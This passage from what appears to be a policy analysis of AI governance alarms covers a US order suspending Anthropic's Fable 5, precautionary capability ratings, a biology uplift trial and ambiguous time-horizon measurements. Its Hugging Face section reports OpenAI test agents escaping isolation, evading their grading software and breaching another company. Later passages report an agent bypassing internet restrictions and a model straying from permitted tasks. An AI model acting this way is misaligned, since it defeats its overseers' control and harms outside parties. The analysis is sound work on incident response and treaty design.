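Anthropic's tests support him on the reported method. After the order, the company's staff gave other models the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including some from competitors, did as well as Fable 5, and they had stayed on sale throughout. If the ability in the report was dangerous, the order therefore removed almost none of the danger. Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, also examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic says they agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily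 strong.

However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Officials may also have feared that someone would find a much broader way past Fable 5's filters than the reported method. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 behind filters, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Anyone who found such a bypass would have had that ability too. Nobody can say whether this would have happened during the 18 days, and Fable 5's return is little evidence either way because the model came back with stronger safeguards. The order was probably a false alarm about the reported method, but we can't tell whether it was needed as a precaution against a worse one.

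Some observers doubt that safety was the motive for the June order. In February the President had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use them for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that the Pentagon's measures seemed designed to punish the company, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Fortune (2026) suggested that the June order, too, might have had more to do with Anthropic than with foreign users. Nobody has shown this, but the government could have removed much of the suspicion by publishing its evidence. The same doubts would arise under an AI treaty whenever tighter rules mainly hurt one country's companies.

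### The cost of 18 days

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a personal website, provides the only measurement of the cost that can be checked in detail. It uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to hundreds of AI models. The table shows four companies' shares of this traffic.

| Company | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
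| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |

Anthropic's share of OpenRouter traffic fell 3.1 percentage points in two weeks, while total traffic grew. The article attributes the fall to the order and says that most of the lost share went to Z.ai, a Chinese company. But the fall is measured from the week Fable 5 launched, when Anthropic's share was unusually high. Measured from the week before, it is 1.5 points. Z.ai also released a strong model on 16 June at a tenth of Fable 5's price, which would have attracted customers even without the order. Google and DeepSeek lost 3.2 and 6.8 points over the same four weeks, though no government had suspended their models. Park's *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46%* traces the rise of Chinese models on OpenRouter back to February.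 The order may have reduced Anthropic's share by anything from zero to about three points, and OpenRouter handles only part of the market.

Anthropic's revenue doesn't settle the matter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi on the prospectus for the company's share sale, puts revenue for July to September at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous three months. thezvi considers this growth slow for Anthropic and suspects the main reason is that customers preferred rival models.

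Other harms are harder to measure. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that tools which automatically switched to Anthropic's newest model could stop working, even where all the staff were American. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to protect important software lost access to it for two weeks, and foreign ones for longer. This last harm reduces safety, so it belongs with e in the formula for the action threshold, because a tightening that takes tools away from defenders averts less of the loss.

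Lifting the order did not restore everything. Anthropic acknowledged that its new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming and sends them to a weaker model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes user complaints that the returned model was worse at programming and refused basic biology questions. Anthropic promised to improve the classifier.

The alarm also affected a competitor, much as wildfire alerts in Chile emptied districts that had received no warning. At the government's request, OpenAI delayed the public launch of its GPT-5.6 model and at first gave it only to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default. It released the model fully in July.

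### Who lost trust

Lewis thinks the order mostly damaged trust in the United States as a supplier, because European and Asian customers now know that Washington can switch off a model without notice. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* makes the same point about governments, which may turn to Chinese models instead. Neither source gives figures.

*Quantitative Analysis* offers some evidence from comments on Hacker News and Reddit, which are popular with programmers. Anger at the government peaked on the day of the order and then faded. Distrust of Anthropic grew from 14 June and exceeded that anger by 2 July, after the company had brought Fable 5 back with tighter filters and limits on use. One popular comment compared Anthropic to a company that sells doomsday devices while calling for their regulation. The article does not include a detailed explanation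 of how the comments were scored, and people who post on these sites are a poor sample of the public. A poll taken before and after the order would be better evidence, but no pollster appears to have published one.

The government had raised the alarm, but if the pattern is real, part of the cry-wolf effect fell on the party that had described the danger. An expert body could be hurt in the same way if a government cited its findings to justify a restriction its members had never proposed.

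People also disagree about whether Anthropic exaggerates the danger or hides it. In October the company's prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Lewis regards warnings like these as partly publicity, but thezvi thought the prospectus played the danger down. The prospectus also warned that the government could take similar action again and that the harm to Anthropic's reputation might be significant whatever the outcome, according to *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Reuters, 2026).

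### Ratings made as a precaution

AI companies have raised quieter alarms about their own products. Several have written policies that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. Anthropic's policy sets AI Safety Levels (ASL), and in May 2025 the company applied the third, ASL-3, to its Claude Opus 4 model. This meant stronger protection against theft and filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed these measures, but had not concluded that it did.

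The two main levels on OpenAI's scale are "High", for capabilities that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical", for those that could open new routes. In July 2025 OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent High in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. It first rated a model High in hacking in February 2026, also as a precaution. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that a coming model, GPT-6 Astra, was Critical in hacking, and on 1 September it gave the model that rating.

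Acting because "we can't rule it out" sets a very low threshold for action, which the theory of tightening can justify when a measure imposes little burden. These measures imposed little burden compared with a lower compute cap, since the companies could still sell the models. OpenAI began releasing even Astra two days after its Critical rating. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI kept the model's full abilities for a small group of testers.

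Nobody can yet tell whether the two biology-related alarms were false, because of the prevention paradox. If nobody makes a weapon with these models, the safeguards may be the reason. A company that rates its own model chooses the tests and decides whether to publish the results. It has a financial reason to avoid false alarms, since filters annoy customers, but it can also benefit from them, since a warning about a product's power can advertise it.

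### A trial of 153 novices

Researchers can sometimes test the capability that a rating assumes. Hong and colleagues did so in a randomised trial, published in February 2026, that is close to the kind of evidence Righetti wanted before a tightening. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted biology tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. About half could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the others had only the internet.

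Only 5.2% of the group with AI (about four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it (about five). But the group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, and when the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

That interval is consistent with both a sceptic's view and a worried official's. At the lower end, AI would make novices about a quarter less likely to succeed, and the ratings would have been false alarms. At the upper end, it would make them more than two and a half times as likely to succeed, and a regulator might well want to tighten the rules.

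A larger trial would narrow the interval, but it would need many participants because so few succeed. If AI really doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. That is four times as many participants as in the existing trial, and all 640 novices would need supervision in laboratories for weeks.

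The trial's results also came late, nine months after Anthropic applied ASL-3 in May 2025. By then developers had released stronger models, so the results provided little evidence about the systems people were using. No expert body could have obtained such evidence within MIRI's thirty days, but one could have run a trial on an existing model in advance and used the result as a baseline for judging the next one.

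### The Hugging Face breach

The clearest example of a danger that people noticed late involved OpenAI's agents. In July 2026 the company tested its models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another. According to Perez, they set up their own message board, reached the open internet and tried to evade the software grading them. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

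Hugging Face's security staff stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. The dates below come from the companies' statements and press reports.

| Date | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face | 0–2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 10 |
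| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, publish detailed reports | 46 |

Agents that doubled their task length every four months would gain only about 5% in nine days, but nine days is a long time for an uncontrolled system to be at work, and the developer did not know that the agents it was testing had escaped. The early public account wrongly described a single system that had strayed from its task. Reports in August described hundreds of agents acting together, apparently to learn how the grading software worked. A council that had to confirm an emergency tightening on day 30 would have voted on the basis of the mistaken account.

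This was a missed trigger, although the harm was limited and no treaty body existed to act on it. OpenAI had raised an alarm five months earlier by rating a model High in hacking. But that rating mainly affected what customers could do, and the breach happened in a test inside the company. A treaty that limited only the release of models would have the same gap. OpenAI rated Astra Critical 50 days after the attack ended, but this doesn't prove the rating was late, because Astra may not have been involved.

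In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado describe eight criteria that governments could use to decide when an incident needs an international response. The first two are whether AI caused the incident and whether it falls within the scope of the rules, which exclude military uses. If both are met, some events count without proof of harm: help with weapons of mass destruction, the theft of a model's parameters, and a developer's loss of control. For anything else, officials would consider whether the incident is part of a pattern, how severe the harm is, whether states must cooperate to contain it, whether it is irreversible, and whether the incident was a near miss others could learn from.

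The Hugging Face breach was a loss of control, so it should have set off an immediate alert. For the first nine days, Hugging Face's staff could see the attack but not its cause. OpenAI had the agents' records but did not realise what they meant. A rule that required only the victim or only the developer to report would have failed. An expert body that received both companies' records could have matched them sooner.

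Gomez and Machado found three features of existing rules, including the EU AI Act, that could lead to missed triggers. Some rules require confirmed harm, which a developer whose model has been stolen may never see. Others apply to single incidents and so miss harms that appear only across many events, such as large-scale manipulation. Some also define a threshold in legal terms that nobody can test quickly, such as a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

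Hugging Face stopped its attackers, but Perez found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI. He started with about 1,400 incidents, used two language models from different companies to classify them, and kept 1,213. The main obstacle to stopping the system was usually a lack of legal authority for informational, economic and social harms, and usually technical for physical harms and AI agents. Many of the incidents were probably too minor to justify a stop, so the 80% figure is not a rate of missed triggers. It also leaves out incidents that nobody noticed or reported.

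### One model, three measurements

An alarm can also fail because nobody knows whether a system has crossed the line. METR, one of the groups that investigated the breach, measures an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026 it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it analysed the model's runs on the same tests. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

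Suppose a treaty required its expert body to lower the compute cap once a system's time horizon reached 40 hours. The table shows what each value would mean, assuming the four-month doubling time from the earlier examples.

| Time horizon | Has it reached the 40-hour trigger? | Distance from the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 11 hours | No | About 7 months before it |
| 71 hours | Yes | About 3 months past it |
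| Over 270 hours | Yes | At least 11 months past it |

The lowest and highest values are a year and a half apart. Without misstating any facts, a government whose company had built the model could insist on 11 hours and demand that nothing change, while its rival could insist on 270 hours and accuse the body of having missed the trigger almost a year ago.

Members who wanted to minimise expected harm could still reach a decision. Suppose they think a system above 40 hours has a 10% chance of being dangerous and one below it has a 1% chance, and that they should tighten the rules when the chance of danger exceeds 2%. They should then tighten unless they are about 89% sure that the 11-hour figure is right. If the three values are equally likely, the chance of danger is 7%, well above the threshold. In that case the uncertainty in the measurement is a reason to act, as it was for the companies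 when they could not rule out a danger.

The parties could avoid much of the argument by fixing the method of analysis when they sign the treaty, but an agreed method can go out of date too. METR considers its current tests unreliable for time horizons above 16 hours because they contain too few long tasks, so they couldn't reliably show when a system had reached a 40-hour trigger. To use that trigger, the parties would have to pay for longer tasks and for skilled people to attempt them, at about a working week per attempt. They would have to do this before systems reached 40 hours, or they would have no reliable test to detect it.

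### Promises to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced a policy in which it had promised to pause the development of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. Under the new policy, according to the news outlets Semafor and Transformer, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A company can therefore remove a trigger it set for itself before anyone uses it, and outsiders have no vote on the change.

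Both companies have nonetheless paused some work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during training. By 25 September OpenAI had said it would suspend all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models until it was confident in new safeguards. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks in internal tests.

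These pauses show that a developer can stop quickly when it has evidence from its own systems. They resemble provisional tightenings but share a weakness with WHO's polio recommendations, because the organisation that imposed the measure also decided when it could end. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a two-week pause was long enough, too long or unnecessary. Most of the pauses also followed an incident, so they could only limit later ones.

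In July, 1,293 employees of leading AI companies called for an international ability to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as Perez recounts. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies and that the industry agree on checkpoints for new capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept the evaluators on its own but slow down only if its competitors do too.

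A company that pauses alone loses customers and its technical lead to competitors, so it needs stronger evidence to act than a group that pauses together. A treaty could reduce these losses by binding all of the main developers. The same company might therefore reasonably support tightening the rules for everyone on evidence that would not persuade it to pause alone.
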